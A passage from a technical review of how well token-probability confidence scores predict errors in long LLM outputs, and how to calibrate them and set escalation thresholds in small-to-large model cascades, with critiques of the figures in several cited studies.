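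Binned calibration is a correction that sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of atoms in its bin that were right. It gave much lower ECE over most of the answer, though ECE was high at the very start before dropping quickly and staying low. The high initial ECE may be because the bins ignore position. Early atoms are right more often than average, so a value based on atoms from the whole answer is too low for them.

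The researchers fitted the bins separately for each combination of model, task and prompting method, using some of its labelled outputs and testing on the rest. The result shows what a developer can achieve with graded examples of the same kind of query. It doesn't show that bins fitted on matrices would work on code, or that bins fitted on last month's queries would still work after the traffic changes. Binned calibration also worsened the ranking of atoms, so it could hurt a cascade that escalates a fixed share of queries.

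*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) seems to find the same pattern in written reasoning. Zhao ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K word problems and converted the average log-probability of each reasoning step into a confidence score. ECE rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

Zhao's result is weak evidence that calibration gets worse within an answer. Zhao had no labels for individual steps, so every step in a solution counts as right if the final answer is right. At the first step, the scores for all 300 problems lay between 0.802 and 0.818, and the average hardly changed at later steps. With nearly constant confidence and one label per solution, ECE can change from step to step mainly because shorter solutions drop out, and the solutions that reach an eighth step probably belong to harder problems. The reported figures also conflict.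 The paper calls the rise monotone across all eight steps but gives a rank correlation of only 0.27 between step and ECE, when a monotone rise would give 1.

Comparisons between tasks can also confuse length with difficulty. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports higher ECE on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on the factual questions in MMLU. The first two need more steps than MMLU, but they also contain different kinds of problems.

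### Earlier mistakes and later ones

In SALT, atoms that followed mistakes were more likely to be wrong. When 15% of the earlier atoms were wrong, the next atom was right only about half the time. Answers with no earlier mistakes usually stayed right. The pattern appeared in most tasks, but models recovered better in the code task and did even worse after mistakes in the Kronecker product task.

This doesn't prove that early mistakes cause later ones, because a weak model, a hard prompt or a missing item that shifts the rest of the list can produce both. To test for a causal effect, Amit and colleagues replaced some right atoms earlier in a model's answer with random wrong ones, and some wrong atoms with right ones. They kept the prompt the same and had the model write the next atom again. Each edit swapped one atom for another, so it didn't shift the list.

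This experiment covered only DNA translation. The correct complement of a base depends only on the input, so changing earlier parts of the answer doesn't change what should come next. In the logic task, a later deduction may depend on an earlier one.

The table gives their estimates for the whole prefix and for its last ten atoms. The slope is the average change in the probability that the next atom is correct when the share of correct atoms goes from 0 to 1. The last three columns give results with the other measure of prefix correctness held fixed.

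| Part of the prefix | Slope alone | Slope with the other part fixed | Average effect of adding errors | Average effect of removing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prefix | 0.42 | 0.37 | −21 points | +8 points |
| Last ten atoms | 0.29 | 0.19 | −16 points | +3 points |

With the other measure fixed, a one-point gain in the accuracy of the whole prefix matters about twice as much as a one-point gain in the accuracy of the last ten atoms. But a single recent mistake seems to do more harm than a single distant one. In an 80-atom prefix, correcting one distant atom raises the accuracy of the whole prefix by 1.25 points, which raises the chance that the next atom is right by about 0.5 points. Correcting one of the last ten atoms also raises the accuracy of those ten by 10 points, so the chance rises by about 2.4 points in total. These figures are rough because the actual effects were not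 linear.

Adding errors hurt more than removing them helped. A system that repairs part of a bad answer and then lets the small model continue may therefore not recover all the accuracy lost to the mistakes. The added errors were random, though, and a model's own mistakes could have different effects.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found the same kind of effect in conversations. They gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers. In each turn, the model looked up a word and added its number to a running total. They then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. They judged each update relative to the previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong.

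Models without a thinking mode did worse as the history contained more errors. Larger models did much better with a long, correct history, but mistakes in it still affected them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) adds that models succeeded with a counter that only went up by 1 each time where they failed with a running total, because each step was much easier. How quickly a model fails therefore depends on more than the number of steps.

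When Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking in Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. But in SALT, reasoning models were as likely as other models to make further mistakes after early ones. The SALT comparison is only an association, and the tasks also differ. Sinha's models could reason before each turn, while a SALT model reasons once and then writes the whole answer. If this explains the different results, a developer could split a long job into turns and let the model think before each one.

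An earlier mistake can also raise confidence. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed answers to multiple-choice questions in the conversation before asking a model to choose. Models had lower entropy after seeing these answers, even wrong ones. Across seven open-weight models, more than 75% of the wrong choices repeated a mistake from the conversation. This would lead a cascade to accept wrong answers, because accuracy falls while the confidence score rises.

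### The effect of length itself

Amit and colleagues compared atoms at different positions in the DNA task and adjusted statistically for how much of the prefix was correct. They did not vary answer length independently. The chance that an atom was correct fell by 43 percentage points along the answer, and 95% of that drop had occurred by about the 67th atom. Without the adjustment, the drop was 50 points.

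The paper describes the effect of length as bounded and treats earlier mistakes as the main cause of later ones. But a drop of 43 points is twice the average effect of adding errors to the prefix. Even for a prefix with no mistakes, the statistical model of the data predicts that accuracy falls from 92% to about 23%. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time if each atom is one of four bases, so the decline may level off only because there is little accuracy left to lose. The 67-atom figure shouldn't be used as a safe length for other tasks.

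As in Majumdar's theory, small independent risks of error also add up over a long answer. A developer who grades whole answers can therefore see accuracy fall with length even if later items are as accurate as earlier ones.

### Facts in ordinary prose

Accuracy also falls as factual prose gets longer, but by much less and apparently for a different reason. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. They found support in Wikipedia or Google Search for 94.5% of the claims in the 100-word biographies and 90.5% of those in the 500-word ones.

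They tested three explanations. First, they changed a fact in the opening sentence, such as the date of birth, and let the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy over the whole continuation rose slightly. Second, they lengthened an earlier section from 100 to about 400 words while keeping a later section at a fixed length. The later section's accuracy changed by only 0.24 points.

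The third explanation was that the model uses its best-known facts first and then runs out. The test compared 400-word biographies about one part of a person's life with biographies that spent 200 words on each of two parts. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% with one topic per biography and 88.3% with two. Other pairs of topics showed similar differences, which supports this explanation.

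The biography result is compatible with SALT, because one wrong birth date is a much smaller change than dozens of wrong bases and has little bearing on what someone did for a living. But it shows that the DNA experiment isn't representative of all long text. For biographies, a shorter answer or a source of additional facts may help more than having the large model start the answer over.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) measured confidence in factual claims from seven models. When the researchers asked a model whether each of its claims was true and used the probability of "True" as the score, confidence tended to fall as the answer went on, as it should if later claims are less reliable. When they used agreement with other sampled answers, confidence was lowest in the middle. Calibration was worse for single claims than for whole responses, where errors in opposite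 directions can cancel. Neither score uses the token probabilities of the original answer, so the study can't confirm SALT's result for mean probability.

### Ranking the parts of an answer

SALT suggests that token confidence would work poorly for picking out the few wrong items in a long answer so that only those go to the large model. Amit and colleagues calculated AUROC within each answer, comparing right and wrong items from the same output. For many models, it was between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance.

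Suppose an answer has 100 items, 10 of them wrong, and the AUROC is 0.6. If the scores of right and wrong items follow bell curves of equal width, the 10 lowest-scoring items include about 1.7 wrong ones on average, compared with 1 for 10 items chosen at random.

Ranking was significantly better for whole lines than for atoms. The gap was large in the words collection task and small in DNA translation, so the best unit depends on the task. The comparison pools units from many prompts, so a score can do well partly by separating easy prompts from hard ones. That helps a cascade choose which queries to escalate, but it doesn't guarantee that the score can find the bad line in a given answer.

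The sum of the log-probabilities within a unit was the best score for ranking. For calibration, the highest token probability in the unit did slightly better than several other scores. Developers may therefore need one score to choose what to escalate and another to estimate the error rate. Scores from token probabilities did better on both ranking and calibration than asking the model for its confidence.

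Better scores may be possible without extra samples. *TRACE* (2026) combines token position, short peaks in uncertainty and a correction for length. In tests on eight models, it ranked answers better than plain likelihood or entropy, and the gains held across answer lengths. These results concern whether an answer as a whole is right, so they don't show whether such a score could find a wrong item inside one.

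### Reasoning and confidence in the final answer

Amit and colleagues also compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same architecture and size. They report in the main text that reasoning raised accuracy by 78.2% and improved ECE by 60.8%, but lowered AUROC by 23.3%, all in relative terms. A 23.3% drop would take an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.54, which is close to useless for deciding when to escalate.

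An appendix to the same paper again puts the median gain in accuracy at about 78%, but it reports much smaller changes in ECE, which improved by about 16%, and AUROC, which fell by about 5%. That drop would take an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.67. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step lowered AUROC by about 2%. A reasoning model with the same instruction had an AUROC about 11.6% below that of an ordinary model without it, but this figure combines the effects of the model and the instruction. The paper doesn't explain why the two sets of figures differ. Both show that ranking gets worse, but the 23.3% loss isn't reliable enough for a developer to plan around.

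The lower ECE seems to come from higher accuracy. When the researchers adjusted for accuracy, reasoning had no significant effect on ECE. If a model is nearly always confident, being right more often brings its accuracy closer to its confidence, even if it is no better at recognising its mistakes.

One likely reason for the worse ranking is that the final answer mostly repeats what the reasoning has already settled, right or wrong. Althoubi (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using Qwen3 models that can turn reasoning on or off without changing their weights.

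Althoubi combined six signals, including the log-probability of the answer, to predict whether the answer was right. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the weight on log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so with reasoning on, a more confident answer counted as evidence of a mistake. The 32-billion-parameter model had a negative weight in both modes. A negative weight is weaker evidence than an AUROC below 0.5, because the signals overlap and the weight on one depends on what the others already capture.

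The usefulness of the final answer's entropy varies between models that answer questions about images. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), its AUROC was 0.492 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and 0.716 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. The entropy of the reasoning had a higher AUROC for both models, at 0.647 and 0.759 respectively. A developer with access to the reasoning tokens should therefore test their entropy as well as that of the answer tokens.

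Agreement between sampled answers held up better in Althoubi's study. With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC for agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on competition mathematics, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on four other sets of questions. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike. On the mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose from 38% to 51%. But the model made fewer mistakes, and agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

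More reasoning can also affect the confidence that models state in words, though the results conflict:

- In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how confident experts were in statements about climate science. Its overconfidence grew from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens.
- *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked only at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. From low to high reasoning, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.
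- *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that larger reasoning budgets could raise confidence more than accuracy in small models, on problems designed to mislead them.
- *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on questions with several correct solutions. Long reasoning lowered confidence as the questions got harder, while short reasoning left it too high.

### Confidence along a reasoning trace

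Scoring the reasoning avoids relying on a few final tokens but brings back length bias. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) examines DeepConf, which averages token confidence over a moving window of 2,048 tokens and scores a solution by its lowest average. Token confidence measures how strongly the model favours its top candidate over the next 19.

The study used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. The AUROC figures compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

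| Score | MATH500 (competition problems) | GSM8K (grade-school problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window of confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, with shorter solutions ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking solutions from shortest to longest worked at least as well as the confidence score. Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score was no better than chance.

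A longer solution has more windows, so its lowest window score tends to be lower. A developer can mistake this effect of the formula for the model becoming less sure. Mallappa measured the effect within individual solutions to MATH500 problems. As the scored part grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest score fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens, it fell by only 0.15, because shuffling breaks up long stretches of low confidence.

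Length can still be a useful score. In Althoubi's tests of eight models, it had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. It also lost accuracy when the questions changed. Counting tokens takes almost no computation, so a more complicated confidence score for reasoning should have to outperform length.

Other studies suggest that changes in uncertainty during reasoning can help predict whether an answer is correct. *ERR+* (2026) found that average token entropy fell more sharply in correct mathematical solutions than in wrong ones. Mallappa's result is a reason to check whether this pattern holds after correcting for length. Zhao instead stopped after each step, sampled five ways to finish the solution and measured how much the final answers varied. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, solutions in which this variation never rose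 were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the rest. This measure still predicted correctness in a test on 300 problems that adjusted for length and other signs of difficulty, but it needs extra samples at every step.

### Which declines with length the evidence supports

| Claim | Where it holds | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Later items are wrong more often | SALT's structured answers | Strong for position, though missing items account for some of the decline |
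| Longer answers have a lower share of correct facts | GPT-4o's biographies and descriptions | Good, but the decline is only a few percentage points |
| Earlier mistakes cause later ones | DNA translation, and running totals without thinking | Strong, because researchers edited the earlier text; the effect was negligible after one changed fact in a biography |
| Mean token probability becomes less calibrated along an answer | SALT's structured answers | Good for uncorrected scores, but untested on ordinary prose with exact labels |
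| Token confidence becomes worse at ranking items later in an answer | No output type yet | Not established; SALT compares ranking between atoms and lines, not between positions |
| Longer reasoning makes final-answer confidence less useful | Some reasoning models | Mixed; reasoning often weakens ranking, but the studies mostly switch it on or off and don't isolate its length |

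## Calibrating the score and setting the escalation threshold

Raw token-probability scores are often miscalibrated, so before relying on a threshold, a developer needs graded examples that show what the scores mean for a particular pair of models and kind of query.

### From graded queries to a threshold

The developer can start from the kind of sample used to measure AUROC, with graded answers from both models. The next three steps each use a different part of the sample:

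1. Fit a *calibration map*, which converts the small model's score into an estimated probability that its answer is wrong.
2. Try different thresholds on that probability and keep the one that best meets a cost or accuracy target.
3. With the map and threshold fixed, measure the cascade's accuracy, cost and accepted errors.

The third step needs fresh data because the threshold that performs best out of fifty probably does so partly by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about formal guarantees. Fitting a threshold favours the examples used to fit it, so a guarantee for those examples doesn't automatically extend to a new query.

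Trying every useful threshold takes little work, because the cascade's decisions change only when the threshold crosses a score in the data. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) sorts the scores and checks each distinct value once, accepting or rejecting tied answers together. Accepting only the correct answers among the ties would overstate the live system's performance, because the live system can't separate tied answers by correctness.

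A developer with a fixed budget sets the threshold to escalate as many queries as the budget allows, while one with an accuracy target escalates as few as needed to reach it. In both cases, the score only needs to rank answers well by how likely they are to be correct, because the developer uses graded data to choose the threshold.

A third method puts a value $V$ on each right answer. Suppose the small model's answer is wrong with probability $p$ and the large model is right with probability $a_L$. Escalation then raises the chance of a right answer from $1-p$ to $a_L$, so it is worthwhile when

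$$p > 1 - a_L + \frac{c_{\text{large}}}{V}.$$

Suppose the large model is right 93% of the time and a right answer is worth ten times the cost of calling that model. The system should then escalate when $p$, the probability that the small model's answer is wrong, is above 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.17. The first term is the large model's error rate, and the second is the cost of calling it divided by the value of a right answer. The small model's cost doesn't affect the threshold because that model has already run. This method needs $p$ to be an accurate probability.

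### Temperature scaling, binning and isotonic regression

*Temperature scaling* adjusts confidence with a single number, $T$. When applied to a finished score, it raises the odds to the power $1/T$. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, which $T = 2$ changes to 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the graded answers. Fitting one parameter takes few examples, but temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so it can't calibrate a model that scores every answer above 0.9 and gets only 40% right. *Platt scaling* can move scores across 0.5 because it adds a second parameter that shifts them all up or down.

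*Binning*, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, can correct errors of any shape. However, it can move two nearly identical scores far apart if they fall on either side of a bin boundary.

*Isotonic regression* sets the boundaries from the data by finding the step function that best fits the outcomes without ever falling as the score rises. Suppose six answers, from the lowest score to the highest, are wrong, right, wrong, right, right and right. The second and third are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both the average, 0.5. The fitted probabilities of being right are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. A real fit uses thousands of answers, so its steps are less extreme.

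Isotonic regression assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. If confident answers are wrong more often, as can happen when a model reasons before answering, it assigns the same probability to a wide range of scores because it cannot reverse their order. It also needs a fair amount of data. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) derives a bound on expected calibration error that shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ graded answers, so halving the bound requires eight times as many graded answers.

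### Why recalibration doesn't change the ranking

Recalibrating the score with a strictly increasing map $\phi$ doesn't change which queries the cascade sends to the large model at a given escalation rate, because $s < t$ exactly when $\phi(s) < \phi(t)$. For example, the 30% of answers with the lowest scores are the same before and after recalibration. The cascade's cost and accuracy at that rate therefore stay the same, and so does the score's AUROC.

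In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) confirmed this for image classifiers that can decline to answer. Temperature scaling greatly improved ECE but did little to narrow the gap between the classifier's ranking and a perfect one. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap more than any other method they tested, because it changed the order of the scores.

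Binning and isotonic regression are not strictly increasing, so they can give different raw scores the same calibrated value. If 40% of the answers share the lowest value and the budget covers escalating 30%, the system has to choose among them. Breaking the ties by raw score uses information that a random choice would discard. SALT's binned calibration had this weakness, and it made the ranking worse even though it lowered the expected calibration error.

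Temperature scaling can also change the ranking if the developer applies it to each token's logits before computing the score. Rabanser and Papernot describe the resulting gains as small. If the score ranks answers badly, the developer needs a different score or more information about each answer, such as its length.

### The cost saving reported for UCCI

Kotte tested this procedure on 75,000 labelled search queries from real use at a photo-management company. The models had to extract up to six details from each query, such as the camera, lens and aperture, and write them as JSON. The small model had 4 billion parameters and the large one 12 billion.

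UCCI's uncertainty score is 1 minus the mean margin over the output. Kotte fitted an isotonic map on 22,500 queries, chose the threshold on 15,000 and tested the cascade on the other 37,500. Kotte measured quality by F1, which combines the share of extracted details that are right with the share of true details that the model finds. The small model scored 0.847 and the large one 0.932. The target for the cascade was 0.91.

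The large model took 3.02 times as long per query as the small one, so Kotte weighted each large-model call at 3.02 and each small-model call at 1. The cascade's reported average was 2.08 per query, 31% less than using the large model for every query. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.12 to 0.03.

However, the cost formula charges an escalated query only for the large model. UCCI can't compute its score until the small model has written an answer, so every escalated query uses both. The escalation rate $\rho$ follows from the reported cost:

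$$(1-\rho)\cdot 1 + 3.02\,\rho = 2.08, \qquad \rho \approx 0.53.$$

Kotte also reports costs for two hypothetical price ratios, and both imply the same escalation rate. Charging for both models when a query is escalated makes the cost 1 + 0.535 × 3.02 = 2.61, so the saving falls from 31% to 13%.

Random escalation would need to send about 74% of queries to the large model to reach the same F1, since 0.91 is 74% of the way from 0.847 to 0.932. (This is approximate, because F1 isn't exactly an average over queries.) The margin therefore helps find the queries worth escalating. But a system that chooses at random doesn't need to run the small model first. It could send 74% of queries straight to the large model and the rest to the small one, at a cost of 0.26 + 0.74 × 3.02 = 2.50, compared with 2.61 for the cascade.

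| Large model's cost relative to the small one | Reported saving | Saving with both models charged | Saving from random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.02 (measured) | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 37% | 27% | 21% |
| 10 | 42% | 37% | 23% |

At these escalation rates, the cascade is cheaper than random routing only if the large model costs more than about 3.6 times as much as the small one. Below that ratio, running the small model on every query costs more than routing by its confidence score saves.

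Kotte's comparisons don't support the conclusion that calibration, not threshold tuning, is the part of the system worth engineering. One baseline, which Kotte calls conformal prediction, applied a threshold to the same raw margin without the isotonic map and cost 2.18, compared with 2.08 with the map. An isotonic map can't reorder the margins, so if both methods reach the same F1, they should escalate nearly the same queries. The cost difference must therefore come from where each threshold fell. The escalation rates differ by about 5 percentage points, which would change F1 by only a few thousandths, and the paper could hide that change by rounding F1 to two decimal places.

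Another pair of results suggests that small differences in the comparison aren't reliable. UCCI's F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.91 as its cost rose from 2.00 to 2.08, although escalating more queries to a better model should raise F1. A threshold on entropy had a cost of 2.31, which is a larger difference, so the comparison is better evidence for using the margin than for calibrating it.

The ECE of 0.03 also needs checking on fresh data, because Kotte measured it on the calibration set. Isotonic regression sets each step of the map to the error rate of the calibration answers in that step, so ECE on those answers should be close to zero whether or not the map works on new ones.

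### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold that limits some kind of error on future queries, whatever the distribution of the scores. They assume that the graded and future queries are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) notes that "calibration" in the method it uses means selecting a threshold statistically, not correcting probabilities.

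A guarantee is only useful if it limits the right error rate. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of them wrong. Its error rate is 20% among accepted answers but 2% among all queries. A cascade can keep the error rate among all queries low just by accepting very few answers.

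Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *RouteNLP*, describe a system with four models, from a small fine-tuned classifier to GPT-4 Turbo. A router picks the model to try first, and the query moves to a more expensive one if average token uncertainty is too high. For each task and model, they set the threshold using 500 graded examples. They take the answers that meet the quality standard and put the threshold at about the 95th percentile of their uncertainty. They state that this guarantees

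$$\Pr[\text{answer is below standard and accepted}] \le 0.05.$$

The quantile actually guarantees something else:

$$\Pr[\text{accepted} \mid \text{answer meets the standard}] \ge 0.95.$$

The threshold limits needless escalations to 5% of the good answers, but it can't limit accepted errors because its calculation doesn't use the uncertainty of the bad answers.

Suppose the small model gets 350 of the 500 examples right and 150 wrong. The rule sets the threshold at the 334th lowest uncertainty among the right answers. If the score is useless, so that wrong answers have the same distribution of uncertainty as right ones, the system accepts about 143 of the 150 wrong answers, or 29% of all queries. If the score is good enough to catch 60% of the wrong answers, the system still accepts the remaining 60, which make up 12% of all queries, more than twice the stated limit.

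*Conformal risk control*, which Sun and colleagues build on, does limit accepted errors. If $k$ of $n$ graded queries are both wrong and accepted, the developer chooses the most permissive threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The 1 added to the numerator covers the case where the next query gets a wrong answer that the threshold accepts. With 500 examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold can accept at most 24 wrong answers. In the example above, the threshold would have to be much stricter than RouteNLP's.

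RouteNLP's rate of accepted errors was 4.2% on its benchmark and 4.8% in an eight-week pilot with about 5,000 customer-service queries a day. Both rates are below 5%, but the threshold rule doesn't explain why. A more likely reason is that the router sends each model mostly queries it can handle, which leaves few errors to accept. The rate rose to 8.1% when the researchers changed the subject area of the queries. Guo, Wu and Yiu recommend using their thresholds as starting values and monitoring the live system, which is sensible whatever formula sets the thresholds.

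A developer may care more about the error rate among the small model's accepted answers, meaning those returned without escalation. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) controls this rate with a *Clopper–Pearson bound*, an upper limit on the true error rate calculated from the number of errors in a sample. If 3 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the bound is 7.6% at 95% confidence. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% at the same confidence takes at least 59 accepted answers if none are wrong, and more if any are.

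Uddin and Bauer chose between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4 from the text of the query, but their threshold method would also work with a token-probability score. They counted an error only if Mixtral was wrong and GPT-4 was right. On GSM8K, with a limit of 30%, the two ways of choosing a threshold gave these results:

| Threshold | Queries kept by Mixtral | Error rate among them | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|
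| Tuned on validation data | 60% | 31.7% | 58% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound | 37% | 28.0% | 35% |

The tuned threshold missed its target by 1.7 percentage points. This is weak evidence that ordinary tuning fails, because the threshold kept only about 670 test queries and the test used a single split of the data. The safety margin had a clearer effect, reducing savings by 23 percentage points.

In longer cascades, Sun and colleagues divide the error limit among the models. They choose the thresholds, then check each model's share of the errors on separate data. If any model fails the check, a fallback policy takes over. In tests with three models, the method gave 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points fewer accepted errors than a single limit for the whole system. But the limit in those tests allowed errors on up to 45% of all queries, which is far too many for most services.

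### Separate thresholds for short and long answers

A guarantee for all queries together can hold even when the error rate among long answers is high. A threshold fitted only on short answers has no guarantee for long ones. The mean token probability is especially risky because it is biased towards long answers. ECE also rose over the course of answers in SALT, so longer outputs may need a larger correction.

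In this invented example, a small model gives 1,000 short and 1,000 long answers, and the developer wants at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong.

| Confidence score | Short answers | Wrong | Long answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 1.00 | 250 | 4 | 300 | 12 |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 250 | 11 | 300 | 42 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 20 | 250 | 80 |
| Below 0.90 | 300 | 100 | 150 | 90 |

A threshold of 0.90 works for short answers. The system accepts 700 of them, and 35 (exactly 5%) are wrong. At the same threshold, it accepts 850 long answers, and 134 (16%) are wrong. The escalation rate falls from 30% for short answers to 15% for long ones, so a developer who tracks only spending would see an improvement.

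Fitting one threshold to the combined data corrects the error rate but wastes money. At a threshold of 0.95, 6.3% of accepted answers are wrong, so the developer has to raise it to 0.98. The system then accepts only 550 of the 2,000 answers and escalates many short answers that were correct.

Separate thresholds work better. With 0.90 for short answers and 0.98 for long ones, the system accepts 1,000 answers, of which 47 (4.7%) are wrong. The escalation rate is 50%, compared with 73% for the single threshold.

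Separate calibration maps for long and short answers can change how answers rank across the two groups, which a single increasing map cannot do. In the raw scores, a long answer at 0.96 ranks above a short one at 0.92. After recalibration, the long answer has a 14% chance of being wrong and the short one 10%, so the system escalates the long answer first.

The same method applies to types of output, such as labels, JSON and prose, whose scores often have different ranges. RouteNLP, for example, sets a separate threshold for each task. However, every group needs its own graded answers. In the example, 12 errors among 300 accepted long answers is a rate of 4%, but the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is about 6.4%, so the developer would need more long answers to certify an error rate of at most 5%. A few broad groups are therefore safer than many narrow ones. Another option is to fit a single regression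 to answers of all lengths, with both score and length as inputs.

### Training the small model to give more useful confidence

If recalibration and better grouping aren't enough, a developer who can fine-tune the small model can try to improve the ranking itself.

*Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (Wang, Augenstein and colleagues, 2024) leaves a token out of the small model's training loss if neither the small nor the large model ranks the correct token first. The small model then uses less of its limited capacity on tokens that even the large model gets wrong, and more on those it can realistically learn. The cascade still uses mean log-probability as its score, so the method adds no computation when the system runs.

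The experiments used two PaLM 2 models, Gecko and Otter. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the method raised the cascade's accuracy by about 2 percentage points for the same amount of computation. The saving at a fixed accuracy is less clear, because the paper's text gives 13% less computation at 87% accuracy, while a figure caption gives 50% less at 86%. Gains on translation and other generation tasks were smaller. The small model became more accurate across all queries on some tasks, but the evidence for better confidence comes only from the tasks where it improved just on the queries it didn't escalate.

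*I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difficult tokens and trains the model to be unsure about them. Its loss, Gatekeeper, rewards high probability on tokens the model predicts correctly and pushes the distribution towards uniform on those it gets wrong. A setting balances the two, because too much emphasis on the second can reduce the model's accuracy. The method may suit multiple-choice questions better than prose, where a token can differ from the reference and still be a good choice.

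Self-REF teaches the model to grade its own answer. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, ran a small model on training questions and added one of two new tokens after each answer, "confident" if it was right and "unconfident" if it was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples, without training it to repeat the wrong answers. When the model answers a new question, the score is

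$$\frac{P(\text{confident})}{P(\text{confident}) + P(\text{unconfident})}.$$

This score is still a token probability, but it comes from a token trained to predict correctness, and it adds only one token to each answer. The next table compares this score with the ordinary token probabilities of a fine-tuned model, showing the share of queries each cascade had to escalate to match Llama 3 70B.

| Small model and dataset | Self-REF: escalated | Self-REF: ECE | Token probability: escalated | Token probability: ECE |
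|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 39% | 0.040 | 90% | 0.081 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenbookQA | 49% | 0.090 | 70% | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 65% | 0.019 | 70% | 0.055 |
| Llama 3 8B, MedQA | 40% | 0.066 | 80% | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 70% | 0.369 | 95% | 0.173 |

In the last row, Self-REF had more than twice the ECE of ordinary token probability but needed far fewer escalations.

The saving on MMLU remains when the cost of both models is counted. If cost is proportional to size, running Llama 3 8B on every question costs 11% as much as running the 70B model, and escalating 39% of questions brings the total to 50% (0.11 + 0.39 = 0.50). The measured time per token also fell by half. Part of this success may be because the small model was fine-tuned and the large one was not. The training also transferred only partly to new questions. Llama 3 8B escalated 70% of MMLU questions after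 training on OpenbookQA, compared with 39% after training on MMLU.

*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes COREA, which uses reinforcement learning to train the confidence that a model states in words. The small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote eight solutions to each of 16,000 mathematics problems and ended each solution with a confidence between 0 and 1. The training rewarded right answers and penalised the difference between the stated confidence and the share of the eight solutions that were right. Across all the test sets, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.12 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

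Zhang and colleagues include the costs of both models for escalated queries, so their savings need no correction. The large model was a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B. The last column shows how much random routing between the same two models saves when it matches COREA's accuracy.

| Test questions | Large model's accuracy | COREA's accuracy | COREA's saving | Saving from random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
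| Mathematics similar to the training problems | 69.0% | 67.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Other mathematics | 79.6% | 77.9% | 21.5% | 16.9% |
| Science and common sense | 71.4% | 69.7% | 16.8% | 18.9% |

COREA clearly beat random routing only on the other mathematics problems. On the rest, the two were about equal, since differences of 2 percentage points are too small to mean much here. The small model's confidence identified harder questions, but having the model write a full solution to every problem cost about as much as identifying them saved. On the first set, the small model's average cost was already a quarter of the large model's, and the escalated problems cost the large model about 13% more than an average problem.

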